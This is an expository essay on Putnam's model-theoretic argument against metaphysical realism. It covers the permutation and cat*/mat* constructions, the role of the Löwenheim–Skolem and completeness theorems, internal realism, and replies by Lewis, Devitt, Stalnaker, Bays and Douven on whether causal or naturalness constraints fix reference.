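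Button's *The Metamathematics of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Arguments* proves a general version of this result. It requires only that the domain contain two things and that the language have a name, or a predicate like "cat" that applies to some things and not to others. A realist who explains truth as a correspondence between words and things therefore faces at least two correspondences that make exactly the same sentences true. If the truth values of sentences are the only basis for choosing among them, nothing makes one of them the right one.

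A realist might answer that the truth values of our sentences across all possible worlds may determine what "cat" applies to, even if their actual truth values don't. Possible worlds are complete ways things might have been. Someone who understands "A cat is on a mat" knows in which of these worlds it would be true, not just whether it is actually true.

Putnam meant his best-known example, from *Reason, Truth and History*, to exclude this. He introduces two predicates, "cat\*" and "mat\*", whose extensions depend on which of three cases a world falls under.

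| Case | The cat\*s are | The mat\*s are | "A cat is on a mat" | "A cat\* is on a mat\*" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Some cat is on a mat, and some cherry is on a tree | the cherries | the trees | true | true |
| (b) Some cat is on a mat, and no cherry is on a tree | the cats | the mats | true | true |
| (c) No cat is on a mat | the cherries | the quarks | false | false |

In case (a), "A cat\* is on a mat\*" is true because a cherry is on a tree. In case (b), it is true because a cat is on a mat. In case (c), it is false because a cherry would have to be on a quark, and quarks are far too small for that. "A cat\* is on a mat\*" therefore has the same truth value as "A cat is on a mat" in every possible world. The actual world belongs to case (a), so cat\*s are in fact cherries. Reinterpreting "cat" as "cat\*" and "mat" as "mat\*" therefore changes what "cat" applies to without changing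 the conditions under which "A cat is on a mat" is true.

On its own the example covers only that sentence. "A cat is on a tree" would come out true in any world of case (a), whether or not a cat had climbed anything, unless "tree" changed its extension too. Statements about how many cats there are would also go wrong, since cats and cherries presumably differ in number. Putnam dealt with this in an appendix to the book. For each possible world $w$, choose a permutation $\pi_w$ of the things that exist there. If $I_w(F)$ is the ordinary extension of a predicate $F$ in $w$, its new extension is

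$$J_w(F) = \{\pi_w(x) : x \in I_w(F)\}$$

with the same change for predicates that apply to pairs, triples and so on. Inside each world the new interpretation is an isomorphic copy of the old one, so every first-order sentence keeps its truth value in every world.

The permutation argument thus shows that the truth conditions of whole sentences don't determine what their parts refer to. It doesn't rule out that something else fixes reference, and permuting what the terms refer to doesn't make a false theory true.

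### From a consistent theory to a true one

The argument about ideal theories comes from the 1977 address, where Putnam calls the ideal theory $T_1$. In steps, it runs:

1. $T_1$ is consistent. Putnam stipulates this, and a theory from which one could derive a contradiction would hardly be ideal.
2. $T_1$ therefore has a model. This is Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem of 1930: if no contradiction follows from a set of first-order sentences by the rules of proof, some interpretation makes them all true.
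3. $T_1$ has a model $M$ with exactly as many objects as the world. Putnam assumes that the world has infinitely many parts and that $T_1$ is right about this. A first-order theory of this kind has models of every infinite size.
4. Matching the objects of $M$ one-to-one with the parts of the world gives an isomorphic copy of $M$ made of real things. This copy is the assignment Putnam calls SAT, and $T_1$ is true under it.
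5. SAT respects observation, because $T_1$ agrees with every observation and SAT makes all of $T_1$ true.
6. SAT respects our theoretical standards, such as simplicity and plausibility, because those standards favour $T_1$.
7. Nothing else could show that SAT is the wrong interpretation. The idea that $T_1$ might be false therefore seems to "collapse into unintelligibility".

A small example shows the difference from permutation. Suppose the world consists of a lamp and three invisible particles, $p$, $q$ and $r$. All three particles are charged, and none of them pushes anything. Our theory is that the lamp glows, that the only other things are three particles, that exactly one particle is charged, and that it pushes the other two. The lamp does glow, so nothing we have observed conflicts with the theory, but the theory is wrong about charge and pushing.

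The theory has a model in the numbers 0 to 3, with 0 as the lamp and 1 as the charged particle. Matching 0 with the real lamp and 1, 2 and 3 with $p$, $q$ and $r$ gives a copy of this model in which "charged" applies to $p$ alone, "pushes" relates $p$ to $q$ and to $r$, and "glows" applies to the lamp, as it should. The theory is true in this copy. No permutation of the correct interpretation could make the theory true, because "charged" would still apply to three particles and "Exactly one particle is charged" would still be false.

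If the theory had included a fourth particle, the construction would have failed because there would have been too few objects. In a footnote, Putnam deals with finite worlds by requiring the theory to be compatible with the actual number of things. An ideal theory can therefore still be false in one respect, by getting that number wrong.

Steps 1 to 4 are stipulation and logic, so a realist who rejects the argument has to find something wrong with SAT. The natural place to look is SAT's relation to observation.

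### Agreement with observation

Putnam's 1977 example is the sentence "There is a cow in front of me". If it belongs to $T_1$, things will look exactly as though there were a cow there, and SAT makes the sentence true. If observation refutes it, SAT makes it false. The truth value of each observation sentence under SAT therefore matches what is observed, but SAT need not connect any of the sentence's words with the thing observed. "Cow" might apply under SAT to distant galaxies, so long as "in front of" changes to match.

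The 1980 version handles this better. Putnam assumes a set $S$ of all the things and events that human beings can observe, including borderline cases, and a list, OP, of which observational words apply to which members of $S$. He also assumes that the ideal theory has a term for every member of $S$ and entails everything on the list. Any model of the theory then contains a stand-in for each observable thing, and Putnam replaces the stand-in with the thing itself. In the new model, "red" applies to exactly those observable things that OP lists as red. The list does not settle how observational words apply outside $S$. Two molecules can touch, for example, although nobody sees them do it, so OP only partly fixes what "touches" applies to.

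Ketland's theorem about Ramsey sentences relies on the same construction, and at this stage Putnam's result is no stronger than Ketland's. It leaves the reference of "electron" undetermined but fixes the observable part of what "cat" and "cherry" apply to. To make the reference of those words indeterminate too, Putnam counts only sense data, the experiences themselves, as observed. The extensions of "cat" and "dog" then vary from one acceptable model to another. He then argues that our past sense data are no easier to refer to than cats are, and that the same holds for present ones, until "one can 'Skolemize' absolutely everything". The extent of the indeterminacy thus depends on how much of what our words refer to can be settled by observation. A realist who thinks that we see cats, and do not infer them from sense data, has a reason to reject the argument at the step where only sense data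 count as observed.

Lewis wondered why Putnam spoke only of ideal theories, since "idealness of the theory doesn't figure in the proof". The proof needs only a consistent theory. Lewis's best guess was that Putnam had a forward-looking view of reference. On such a view, a detective might use "Jack the Ripper" for whoever fits the theory that investigation would eventually reach, rather than the detective's current theory.

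The 1980 construction suggests another answer. It requires the theory to fit OP, and a theory with false predictions doesn't fit. But this requirement excludes only theories that conflict with what we can observe. The construction doesn't require beauty or simplicity, so an ugly theory that agreed with OP would also pass. Two theories could even agree about everything observable, contradict each other about the rest, and both be true, each under its own interpretation, which is at least as hard to accept as Putnam's conclusion.

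### What the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem adds

"Models and Reality" opens with the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, which is much of the reason the argument has a reputation for being technical. The upward form of the theorem supplies the models of every infinite size in step 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Completeness Theorem* uses the theorem again to project the model onto the world, but this step needs only an isomorphic copy of the model.

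Thoralf Skolem used the downward form to raise a puzzle in 1922. A set is countable if its members can be paired off with some or all of the natural numbers. One can prove in set theory that the real numbers are not countable. But set theory, if it has a model at all, has a countable one, in which even the set serving as the real numbers has only countably many members. There is no contradiction, because "uncountable" in that model means only that the model contains no suitable pairing, though one may exist outside it. Putnam took this to show that the axioms cannot capture the intended notion of a set, even with the rest of science added.

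Countable models of this kind differ in size from the intended model, so they are not copies of it. This matters a great deal for mathematics but, as Lewis pointed out, much less for the argument about ideal theories. That argument requires only that "(almost) any world can satisfy (almost) any theory", where the exceptions are worlds with too few things and inconsistent theories. If a consistent theory is by definition one with a model, we need only copy the model's structure onto the things in the world. The completeness theorem allows us to define consistency by rules of proof instead, and the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem shows that any infinite world is big enough for a theory with an infinite model. Lewis treated both theorems as minor additions to the argument. We thought that an ideal theory could be wrong about all sorts of things, and learning that it cannot be wrong about which infinite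 size the world has adds little to the surprise.

Since both theorems concern first-order logic, a realist might prefer a stronger language. In second-order logic, some theories have only countable models, and these theories could misdescribe an uncountable world. The completeness theorem also fails, so a theory might have no model even if no contradiction can be derived from it. Putnam replied that our use of second-order variables doesn't settle whether they range over every set or only some. If they range over only some, the completeness theorem holds.

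The permutation argument does not depend on the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem. The philosopher Gila Sher points out in *The model-theoretic argument* that the theorem applies to standard first-order logic, but isomorphic copies of a model exist for any logic with models of the usual kind. A stronger logic can therefore restrict which models make an ideal theory true without helping to fix the reference of "cat" to cats.

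### The status of the logical words

Both arguments keep the meanings of "not", "every" and "is identical to" fixed and leave all other words open to reinterpretation. Lewis complained about this special treatment, crediting the complaint to Robert Farrell, and suggested that Putnam was perhaps conceding points that his argument did not need.

Putnam's 1977 address supports that suggestion. He remarks that even an inconsistent theory could be true if we stuck to it in a stable way, because we could reinterpret its logical words. For instance, "It is raining and it is not raining" is true if "and" means what "or" ordinarily means. So if the logical words can be reinterpreted too, a theory doesn't even need to be consistent to be true, and a realist is worse off than before.

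Sher offers a principled reason for treating logical words differently from predicates. We can think of "some" as standing for a property of sets, namely having at least one member. A permutation of the world turns sets with members into sets with members and leaves the empty set empty, so "some" stands for the same property afterwards. The same is true of identity and of "exactly three". Permuting an interpretation therefore never changes how many things there are. This also explains why an ideal theory can be wrong about the number of things, because a claim like "There are exactly four things" contains only logical words, so there is nothing in it to reinterpret.

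This shows that permutations cannot produce rival readings of the logical words. It doesn't explain what connects "some" with having a member, and other methods, such as exchanging "and" for "or", do produce rival readings. So Lewis's question about where the logical words got their meaning remains open.

Sher also makes the broader objection that it would be odd to use models to find out what nonlogical words stand for. Alfred Tarski designed models to identify which sentences follow logically from which, and for that purpose they have to ignore what those words stand for. This is a fair warning against treating reference as a matter of choosing a model, but it doesn't defeat the permutation argument, which relies only on the fact that two assignments of things to words make the same sentences true.

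### Bays's challenge to the mathematics

In papers from 2001 and 2007, Timothy Bays argued that Putnam cannot prove the result he needs without assuming more mathematics than his opponent has to accept. Suppose a realist accepts a theory $T_0$, and Putnam uses some further theory to prove that $T_0$ has an unintended model. As Button presents the dilemma, a realist who does not accept the further theory can reject the proof. A realist who accepts it need not be troubled by the result, because Putnam has found an unintended model for only part of what the realist believes.

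Bays's main target was an argument in "Models and Reality" about the axiom of constructibility, $V = L$. According to this axiom, every set belongs to $L$, a hierarchy in which each set is definable from earlier ones. Gödel thought the axiom was false. If a coin were tossed endlessly, the positions of the heads would form a random set of numbers, and there seems to be no reason why such a set should belong to $L$. Putnam claimed that, whatever the outcome, some model of set theory contains the set and still makes $V = L$ true, and that therefore no observation could count against the axiom.

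Putnam's proof has a gap, because it applies the downward Löwenheim–Skolem theorem to $L$, which is too large to be a set, and the theorem holds only for models whose domains are sets. One can repair the proof by assuming that there is an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size too large to reach from below by the usual operations on sets. But standard set theory does not prove that there is one, so a realist about standard set theory can give both of Bays's replies. Button concedes this and adds that a realist can also exclude Putnam's models directly by including the denial of $V = L$ among the axioms.

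He does not concede that the dilemma affects the other arguments. The completeness theorem follows from a very weak system of arithmetic, so any realist who accepts a reasonable amount of mathematics can prove, inside $T_0$, that if $T_0$ is consistent then it has a model consisting of natural numbers. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, $T_0$ cannot prove its own consistency, but the realist thinks $T_0$ is true and therefore has to think it consistent. If the realist adds the statement that $T_0$ is consistent, the argument applies in the same way to the resulting stronger theory.

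The permutation theorem assumes just as little, and it starts from a given model, so it doesn't have to produce one. The realist already regards the world as the correct interpretation of some theory, so Button can conclude, "If there is a world at all, then there is a permuted world". His defence seems right. The argument about constructibility concerned a special question in set theory, whereas the argument about ideal theories relies on completeness and copying, which realists can hardly reject.

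### Internal realism

Putnam offered radical indeterminacy as a reduction to absurdity of metaphysical realism, not as a view he accepted. In "Models and Reality" he traces the mistake to two steps. We first explain understanding a language as knowing how to use it. Then we imagine models existing independently of any description and ask which of them the language is about, as though all our use of the language had not given it an interpretation. Putnam writes that accepting this means accepting "a problem which can only have crazy solutions", such as the idea that the mind grasps the right correspondence by some non-natural power. He thought that a causal theory of reference would not help either, because the word "causes" needs an interpretation as much as "cat" does. He concluded that "either the use already fixes the 'interpretation' or nothing can".

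Putnam called the alternative internal realism. One part is an ordinary scientific account of language, on which speakers build a representation of their surroundings, and the correspondence between their words and things helps explain why talking gets them what they want. The other part is a theory of understanding that he took from the British philosopher Michael Dummett. On this theory, to understand "I see a cow" is to know what would verify it, which can be explained without mentioning reference. Once we understand "cow", we can define "refers" within our own language, and "'Cow' refers to cows" follows trivially. An interpretation that exchanges cats and dogs is unintended because we do not intend "cat" to refer to dogs.

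A metaphysical realist can say the same words, but Putnam claims that they don't help, because the realist still has to explain how the sentence about "cat" got its own interpretation. The difference depends entirely on the theory of understanding. Putnam warns that verification has to replace truth conditions at every level, including in talk about verification itself. If someone makes an exception for sense data, for example, they again face the question of which correspondence is correct, now for words about sense data.

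Putnam also changed his account of truth. In *Reason, Truth and History*, he wrote that "truth is an idealization of rational acceptability": a true statement is one that we would be justified in accepting under ideal conditions. As *Putnam's Internal Realism in Retrospect* (2018) explains, knowledge still differs from everyday justified belief, because ordinary justification falls short of the ideal. *Truth as Sort of Epistemic* (Wright 2000) cautions against equating this view with that of Peirce, who described truth as the result to which enough inquiry is destined to lead. Putnam does not predict where inquiry will lead. On his view, it follows from what truth is that an ideal theory cannot be false, so SAT is no longer needed to establish this.

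Internal realism also rejects a single inventory of the world. Putnam's 1977 example is a universe consisting of one straight line. In one description, the line contains points as well as segments. In another, there are only segments, and talk of points is an indirect way of talking about series of shrinking segments. A third description recognises only segments with rational end points and treats all others as constructions out of these. The first two descriptions imply that there are uncountably many things, and the third that there are countably many. If all three are equally good, even the number of things depends on the description. The 1977 argument allowed an ideal theory to be wrong only about the size of the world, and that would then no longer be a mistake about a world independent of theories. Step 3, which compares a model with the size of the world, is undermined too, but Putnam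 had borrowed it from the realist for the sake of argument.

Lewis doubted that this was a case against realism. Even if the argument worked, there would still be a world that we did not invent, with parts belonging to countless classes and relations. The problem would be that there were too many intended interpretations, whereas traditional anti-realists claim that there is no such world or that our words cannot refer to it. Lewis described internal realism as "realism feigned", a plan to talk exactly as realists do without meaning to describe a world that might have been otherwise. According to PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, Michael Devitt replied in 1983 that internal realism was a version of idealism. Lewis's point is a good reply to the idea that the argument does away with the world itself. It is less help to a realist who also holds that truth is correspondence, since that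 realist still has to explain which correspondence truth is.

Putnam held the position until about 1990. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Putnam, Hilary (1926–2016)* (2017), he finally abandoned it because he came to think that explaining truth by verification amounts to solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists. In *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Search for Common Sense Realism*, he blames some of the argument's assumptions rather than the argument itself. His critics had never questioned these assumptions, which he thought nearly all philosophers since Descartes had shared.

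## Lewis's diagnosis and the dispute over "just more theory"

Lewis thought Putnam went wrong by questioning what every nonlogical term refers to at once. He argued that Putnam's argument refutes one account of reference, global descriptivism, which Putnam had taken to be the only one open to a realist. Global descriptivism extends a more modest account that Lewis thought largely correct.

### Jack the Ripper

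Lewis imagines a detective who announces that Jack the Ripper did various things. He takes the detective to be partly guessing that a single person did them all, and partly stipulating that "Jack the Ripper" names that person, if there is one. The other words in the announcement already refer, so the description they form can give the new name a referent. This is local descriptivism, the same idea Lewis used to define theoretical terms in his 1970 paper.

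Description theories had a poor reputation by 1984, mainly because of Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*. Lewis thought that a liberal enough version could survive Kripke's attack. A description may mention the speaker's own words and what causes them, so people who cannot tell a beech from an elm can still associate "beech" with the trees that are, in a certain way, the causal source of their uses of the word. The description also need not fit perfectly, because the name can refer to whatever comes closest to fitting it. If two candidates come equally close, the name refers equally to both. Lewis cites Hartry Field's example of "mass" in Newton's physics, which has two about equally good candidates in relativity theory. Lewis did not deny that this moderate indeterminacy exists, in which the rival interpretations have much in common.

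Under local descriptivism, a theory can easily be false. Suppose the detective's theory is that Jack the Ripper committed two particular murders, when in fact a different person committed each. The theory is false, because "committed" keeps its ordinary reference and nobody fits the description. Now suppose that "committed" is also a new word, introduced by the same theory. Lewis allows a theory to introduce several terms together, as when a detective who suspects a couple names both Jack the Ripper and Jill the Slasher. The theory then requires only that somebody stand in some relation to both murders. Everybody does, because we can pair any person with each murder and those two pairs make up a relation, so the theory is now trivially true.

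### The whole vocabulary as one family

Local descriptivism explains how speakers who can already refer to some things come to refer to others, but not how their first words got their reference. Applying the same method to the entire nonlogical vocabulary would require no old words, except perhaps the logical ones. The theory that introduces the terms would be everything the speaker believes, and the correct interpretation would be the one that makes this total theory true, or as nearly true as possible. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, points out that the total theory then has the same content as its Ramsey sentence with every nonlogical term replaced. By Newman's theorem, that content is little more than a claim about how many things there are.

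Stalnaker explains why a defensible version needs the phrase "as nearly true as possible". Without it, either all of a speaker's beliefs are true or none of the speaker's predicates applies to anything. With it, the total theory settles what the predicates apply to, and each belief can then be true or false on its own. But the phrase rarely helps against Putnam's paradox if any set can be an extension, because a perfect interpretation is then nearly always available, and an imperfect one can be correct only if no perfect one is.

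Lewis's reduction to absurdity can be set out in five steps:

1. The correct interpretations of our language are the ones that make our total theory true, if there are any. This is global descriptivism.
2. Almost any world supplies an interpretation that makes almost any theory true. The only exceptions are inconsistent theories and worlds with too few things.
3. A theory is true if it is true in all the correct interpretations.
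4. Therefore our total theory is true, unless it is inconsistent or the world has too few things.
5. But a consistent theory can be false in a world with enough things.

Step 4 follows from the first three steps and contradicts step 5. Step 2 is a matter of logic, and Lewis refuses to give up either step 5 or the general picture of truth behind step 3, so he concludes that global descriptivism is false. It may be part of the truth about reference, but something else must constrain which interpretations are correct. In the earlier example of the lamp and the three charged particles, this constraint would have to rule out the interpretation on which "charged" applies to only one of the particles.

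Lewis offers no independent argument for step 5. He thinks it is more certain than any philosophical theory of reference, and the metaphysical realist Putnam attacks accepts it by definition. Putnam could therefore agree that steps 1 and 5 conflict, but he thought a realist had nothing better to replace step 1.

### Present theory and ideal theory

The reductio does not require the total theory to be ideal, so Putnam may have claimed less than his argument supports when he exempted only ideal theories from error. The argument would then show that whatever we believe now is true, and he would have singled out ideal theories only because realists and Peirceans disagree about those. But Lewis wondered why, in that case, Putnam did not accuse realists of the greater absurdity that even their non-ideal theories are bound to be true.

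That question is one reason why Lewis preferred the forward-looking reading, on which the ideal theory fixes reference. There is also a good logical reason to read Putnam this way. Suppose instead that our present total theory fixes reference, and that it contradicts the ideal theory somewhere, as it surely does. Every correct interpretation then makes our present theory true, and so makes the ideal theory false, because no interpretation makes two contradictory theories true. Scientists who corrected our beliefs would always be replacing truths with falsehoods. To reach Putnam's conclusion, we have to let the ideal theory settle in advance what our words refer to now, which also allows our present beliefs to be mistaken.

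Igor Douven thinks that Lewis still conceded too much. In *A Note on Global Descriptivism and Putnam's Model-Theoretic Argument* (1999), he argues that global descriptivism, on its only reasonable reading, does not imply that an ideal theory must be true. The reductio still works against this objection if some other theory fixes reference, because it is hard to believe of any theory that, if it is consistent, it can be wrong only about how many things there are.

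### The case for "just more theory"

Putnam often mentions "operational and theoretical constraints", such as agreement with observation and simplicity. Lewis reads these as helping to determine which theory is ideal, and as affecting reference only through that theory. They are therefore part of global descriptivism and can't supply the further constraint that Lewis thought necessary.

A realist might propose a constraint on reference from outside the theory. For example, they might say that "cat" applies to cats because cats, and not cherries, cause us to use the word. Putnam replies that this proposal is itself made of sentences, which need interpreting like any others. Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, quote his blunt 1980 statement that adding a causal theory of reference to the language of science "is just adding more theory".

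The permutation that swaps cats with cherries shows how the reply works. In the permuted interpretation, "causes" relates a cherry to an utterance whenever the cat swapped with it caused that utterance. The sentence "Cats cause us to say 'cat'" is therefore true there, and so is every other true sentence of the causal theory. The same is true of any constraint a realist might state, whether it concerns causation, evolution or the structure of the world.

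The realist will say that causation itself fixes reference, not the word "causation". But the realist's explanation has to be about causation, and the word "causation" could stand for countless relations without changing the truth of anything we say. Until something connects the word with one of them, the realist seems not to have specified a constraint.

In the 1977 address, Putnam imagines someone trying to show which relation connects a sign with its object. Holding up a card with "COW" on it does not help, and neither does holding up a second card with "REFERS" or "CAUSES" on it. He later wrote that no word is "glued to one definite relation with metaphysical glue", and that anyone who supposes otherwise holds a magical theory of reference. Putnam can say all this and still think that the causal theory is good science, as Lewis was sure he did. Putnam's complaint is that a metaphysical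 realist cannot use the theory to explain how words came to have determinate reference.

### Stating a constraint and conforming to it

Lewis replies that Putnam has misunderstood what a constraint on reference is. For any proposed constraint C, "an intended interpretation must conform to C itself," not merely make our statement of C true.

The two requirements come apart in the case of cats and cherries.

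| | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Cat" applies to | cats | the swapped cherries |
| "Causes" relates | causes to their effects | a cherry to whatever its partner cat causes, and so on |
| "Cats cause us to say 'cat'" is | true | true |
| Things that "cat" applies to cause us to say "cat" | yes | no |

Both interpretations make the sentence in the third row true, which is all that Putnam's construction guarantees. The fourth row describes what happens between animals, fruit and speakers. Permuting an interpretation doesn't change those facts, and they rule out the permuted interpretation if the causal constraint is correct.

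Devitt had already made this point in his 1983 review of Putnam. Devitt (1997), in *On Determining Reference*, adds that Clark Glymour made it independently in 1982, and that Putnam himself later stated it very well when he wrote that, for the realist, reference "is fixed by causation itself". If Putnam asks how the word "cause" got its reference, Devitt gives the same kind of answer as for "cat", and would do the same for every word in the explanation. Putnam accused the realist of begging the question. Ernest Sosa called this an impasse, but Devitt disagrees because he thinks Putnam only repeated his original reply. Button and Walsh (2015), in *Structure and Categoricity*, explain the realist's view that if causation does fix reference, then reinterpreting "causation" is just misinterpreting it.

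*Dasgupta's Detonation* (Sider 2022) restates the disagreement in terms of two kinds of descriptivism. A pure descriptivist holds that an interpretation is correct as long as it makes certain sentences true. A mixed descriptivist also requires the interpretation to meet some condition other than the truth of a sentence. Treating this additional condition as more theory turns mixed descriptivism back into pure descriptivism, and Putnam needs an argument for doing that.

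The distinction between adding a sentence to a theory and disqualifying an interpretation seems sound, and the model theory covers only the addition of sentences. So the just-more-theory reply does not prove that constraints on reference are impossible. But Lewis's distinction doesn't establish that any particular constraint is correct. Lewis infers that there must be a correct one, "whether or not we can find out what it is", because Putnam's conclusion is plainly false.

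### Why the distinction looks suspect

Lewis admits that his reply may not be convincing, and that Putnam can seem to be "onto something deep and right". He offers two explanations for this.

One of Lewis's points concerns the rules of philosophical debate and generalises a point of Devitt's. A challenger asks how determinate reference is possible, and a respondent describes a constraint. The challenger then says that the description is unequivocal only if its own words have determinate reference, and asks for an explanation of that. Repeating the first answer begs the question, and any different answer is open to the same challenge. Lewis concludes that "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another", since the respondent cannot win even if the original description was correct and the constraint it describes does give its words determinate reference.

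He compares the challenger to the tortoise in a story by Lewis Carroll. The tortoise accepts the premises of a simple argument but refuses to draw the conclusion until someone writes down the rule of inference as a further premise. It then demands another premise linking the enlarged set to the conclusion, and so on without end. The usual moral is that following a rule differs from accepting a statement of it. In much the same way, conforming to a constraint on reference differs from accepting a statement of the constraint.

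Some readers may still suspect an infinite regress, because the philosopher who proposes a constraint is also a speaker. Stalnaker rejects this worry. The constraint belongs to an outside account of how speakers, as things in the world, are related to what they talk about, and the speakers being interpreted don't have to believe in it. The account has to be stated in some language, but so does any theory, and we should expect a good theory of reference to apply to the theorist's own words too.

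Lewis's other explanation, which he found more instructive, concerns voluntarism, the view that if a theory of reference is true, we make it true. Lewis took the main lesson of the paradox to be that voluntarism is false. What we say and think doesn't settle what we refer to or how reference gets settled. Voluntarism is tempting because language is a matter of human convention and we may use words as we like, and Putnam seems to assume something of the kind when he writes, "We interpret our languages or nothing does". But if we impose a constraint by stipulating it, the stipulation is something we say or think, so it belongs to our total theory and Putnam's construction applies to it. On the voluntarist view, therefore, every constraint really is just more theory.

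Voluntarism would also explain why Putnam exempted supernatural constraints. He allowed that people who believe in a direct mental grasp of objects escape his argument, although he thought their view unscientific. Lewis found this puzzling, because the sentence "The mind grasps cats" is as open to reinterpretation as any sentence about causes. He could not see why holding Nana in "noetic rays" should fix reference any better than holding her in our hands. The exemption makes sense if believers in such powers deny that we create reference by stipulation, but a naturalist can deny that too.

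Stalnaker thinks we did not need Putnam's paradox to see that something was wrong with voluntarism here. It is incoherent to explain what words refer to by what speakers intend while also treating the reference of words as prior to the content of thoughts. But if thoughts already have content, a speaker can give a word its reference by intending to. This is a fair correction to Lewis. It allows for ordinary stipulation, but we still have to explain what gives intentions their content.

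### What a causal link can and cannot settle

A causal constraint is the most familiar candidate. As Stalnaker summarizes Devitt's 1983 proposal, a word must refer to whatever plays a certain part in causing the speaker to use it. Lewis mentions two ways to develop such an idea. Causal links might rule out some interpretations and leave global descriptivism to select among the rest, or a causal theory might replace global descriptivism.

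Causal descriptivism sounds similar to a genuine causal theory but puts the causal link inside a description. According to a genuine causal theory, "Nana" refers to Nana because a suitable causal chain leads from her to our uses of the name, whatever we believe about that chain. A causal descriptivist says that we associate the name with a description, roughly "the cat at the far end of such-and-such a causal chain", and that the name refers to Nana because she fits it. The two views can give the same result as long as "causal" and "cat" already refer. But when the reference of every word is in question, so is the reference of "causal", and the description becomes more theory that Putnam can reinterpret. Lewis therefore warned causal theorists, "don't trade in your genuine causal theory for causal descriptivism".

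Yet Lewis preferred causal descriptivism. He thought the causal theory often works, but less often than its supporters suppose. Sometimes a noncausal description does better, and sometimes causal and descriptive considerations conflict. A descriptivist can handle all these cases by combining causal and noncausal descriptions in one cluster. This made causation part of the theory, so it couldn't serve as his further constraint on reference. He looked for that constraint in the referents themselves, and proposed that natural properties are better candidates than arbitrary sets. Schwarz, in *Lewis on magnetism*, denies that this combination of descriptivism and naturalness was ever Lewis's considered view.

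Philosophers who keep a genuine causal constraint still have to explain how it fixes reference for many kinds of words. Lewis judged in 1984 that there was a fairly well developed causal theory for the names of people and places, and a sketchy one for the names of chemical substances and species, but he had no idea how such a theory would go for the word "in". Numbers are harder still, because they don't cause anything. Button observes that we can permute only the objects that have no causal powers, so even if a causal constraint stops "cat" from applying to cherries, it can't explain why "27" refers to 27.

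Even a causal link between the word "cat" and cats doesn't fully settle what the word refers to. Suppose a child learns the word from meeting Nana. Nana is a cat, but she is also a feline, as lions are, and a mammal, so the encounter connects the word with a member of all three kinds. The name "Nana" raises a similar problem. Anyone who sees her sees only part of her body, during only part of her life, so the name is connected with those parts as well as with the whole cat. Devitt and Kim Sterelny call this the qua-problem, because a causal theory has to explain why the word is linked to Nana *qua* cat, that is, as a cat and not as a mammal. Devitt doubts that theories based on a word's causal history can solve it alone.

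The child's other beliefs may help. A child who calls Nana a cat but won't call the neighbour's dog one probably doesn't mean "mammal" by "cat". This is the mixed view, on which causal links rule out cherries and we choose among the remaining kinds by how well they fit what speakers say.

Putnam also raised two objections to causal theories that do not depend on the just-more-theory reply. One, from 1989, uses the predicates "cat\*" and "mat\*" from *Reason, Truth and History*. Since "A cat is on a mat" and "A cat\* is on a mat\*" have the same truth value in every possible world, he claimed that they describe the same event, so nothing could be causally connected with one and not the other. Devitt finds this hard to accept, but points out that it wouldn't matter anyway, because the causal theory is about how the word "cat" is related to cats, not to the event of some cat's being on some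 mat. In the actual world cat\*s are cherries, and cherries have different effects from cats.

Putnam's deeper objection is that we, not the world, single out one part of an event's total cause as "the" cause, depending on our interests, and treat the rest as background conditions. Devitt answers that a causal theorist need not deny this, and needs only some basis in nature for distinguishing the causal relation of "Nana" to Nana from its relation to the neighbour's dog Fido. He finds it plausible that such a basis exists, but admits he has nothing interesting to say about what it is. He adds that if the objection succeeded, it would count equally against every causal notion in psychology, economics and history.

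By 1997 Devitt no longer thought that his original reply to Putnam was entirely adequate. Causal relations are everywhere, and dogs also have some causal connection or other with our uses of "cat". One could therefore describe a different causal relation that links "cat" to dogs, and call the result reference\*. A causal theorist can say how reference differs from reference\*, but should also say why the difference matters. Devitt's answer is that reference helps to explain what people do. A woman who thinks "I love that cat" strokes Nana, and she does so partly because her thought is about cats. That it also refers\* to dogs explains nothing. Similarly, if she believes that a certain action will get her some $y$, and acts on the belief successfully, what she gets is what her term for $y$ refers to, and need not be what it refers\* to. (Shamik Dasgupta has since raised a similar difficulty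 for Lewis's appeal to natural properties.)

### Does the reply beg the question?

Putnam's defenders usually say that critics like Devitt have mistaken the form of the argument. According to Pérez Otero (2002), in *Reasoning about Non-Actual Possibilities*, Jussi Haukioja made this point against Timothy Chambers, who had taken Putnam to assume that any theory with a model is true. Haukioja replied that Putnam does not believe this, but claims that a metaphysical realist cannot consistently deny it.

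Douven worked out a version of this defence in detail in *Putnam's Model-Theoretic Argument Reconstructed* (1999). On his reading, the just-more-theory reply is legitimate and Putnam's argument as a whole is valid. Douven attributes three commitments to the realist: any empirical theory may be false, truth is correspondence, and theories of reference are empirical theories. He then takes the causal theory very broadly, as the claim that causation or some other natural relation fixes reference. Pérez Otero simplifies the argument as follows.

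1. The broad causal theory is empirical, so it might be false. There is a possible world in which no natural relation fixes reference.
2. Suppose that we are considering such a world, which has as many things as the theory requires.
3. If nothing singles out one correspondence between words and things, a theory is true as soon as it is true under some correspondence. Douven grants Putnam that this follows from the realist's conception of truth.
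4. The broad causal theory is consistent, so it is true under some correspondence in that world.
5. The broad causal theory is therefore true in that world, which contradicts the supposition.

Putnam's critics had objected that he simply assumes the causal theory is false. In Douven's reconstruction, he assumes this only at step 2, for the sake of argument, and his final conclusion that the realist's three commitments are inconsistent doesn't depend on it. The reconstruction also explains that the argument doesn't apply to believers in a supernatural grasp of objects because they don't regard their theory of reference as empirical.

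Pérez Otero has a minor doubt about step 1. The claim that water is H₂O is empirical, and evidence could in principle lead us to give it up. But many philosophers hold that, if true, it is true in every possible world. So a realist can admit that a theory might turn out to be false without admitting that it is false in some possible world. Pérez Otero does not press the point, because a theory of reference seems less likely than a chemical identity to be a necessary truth.

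His main objection is to step 3. A realist who knows how abundant models are will not say that truth becomes so easy when nothing fixes reference. They would sooner give up the correspondence conception of truth for such a world. Even a realist who accepted step 3 for our world would have no reason to extend it to others. The difference between being true and merely having a model would then be an accident of our world, which is hardly a realist view.

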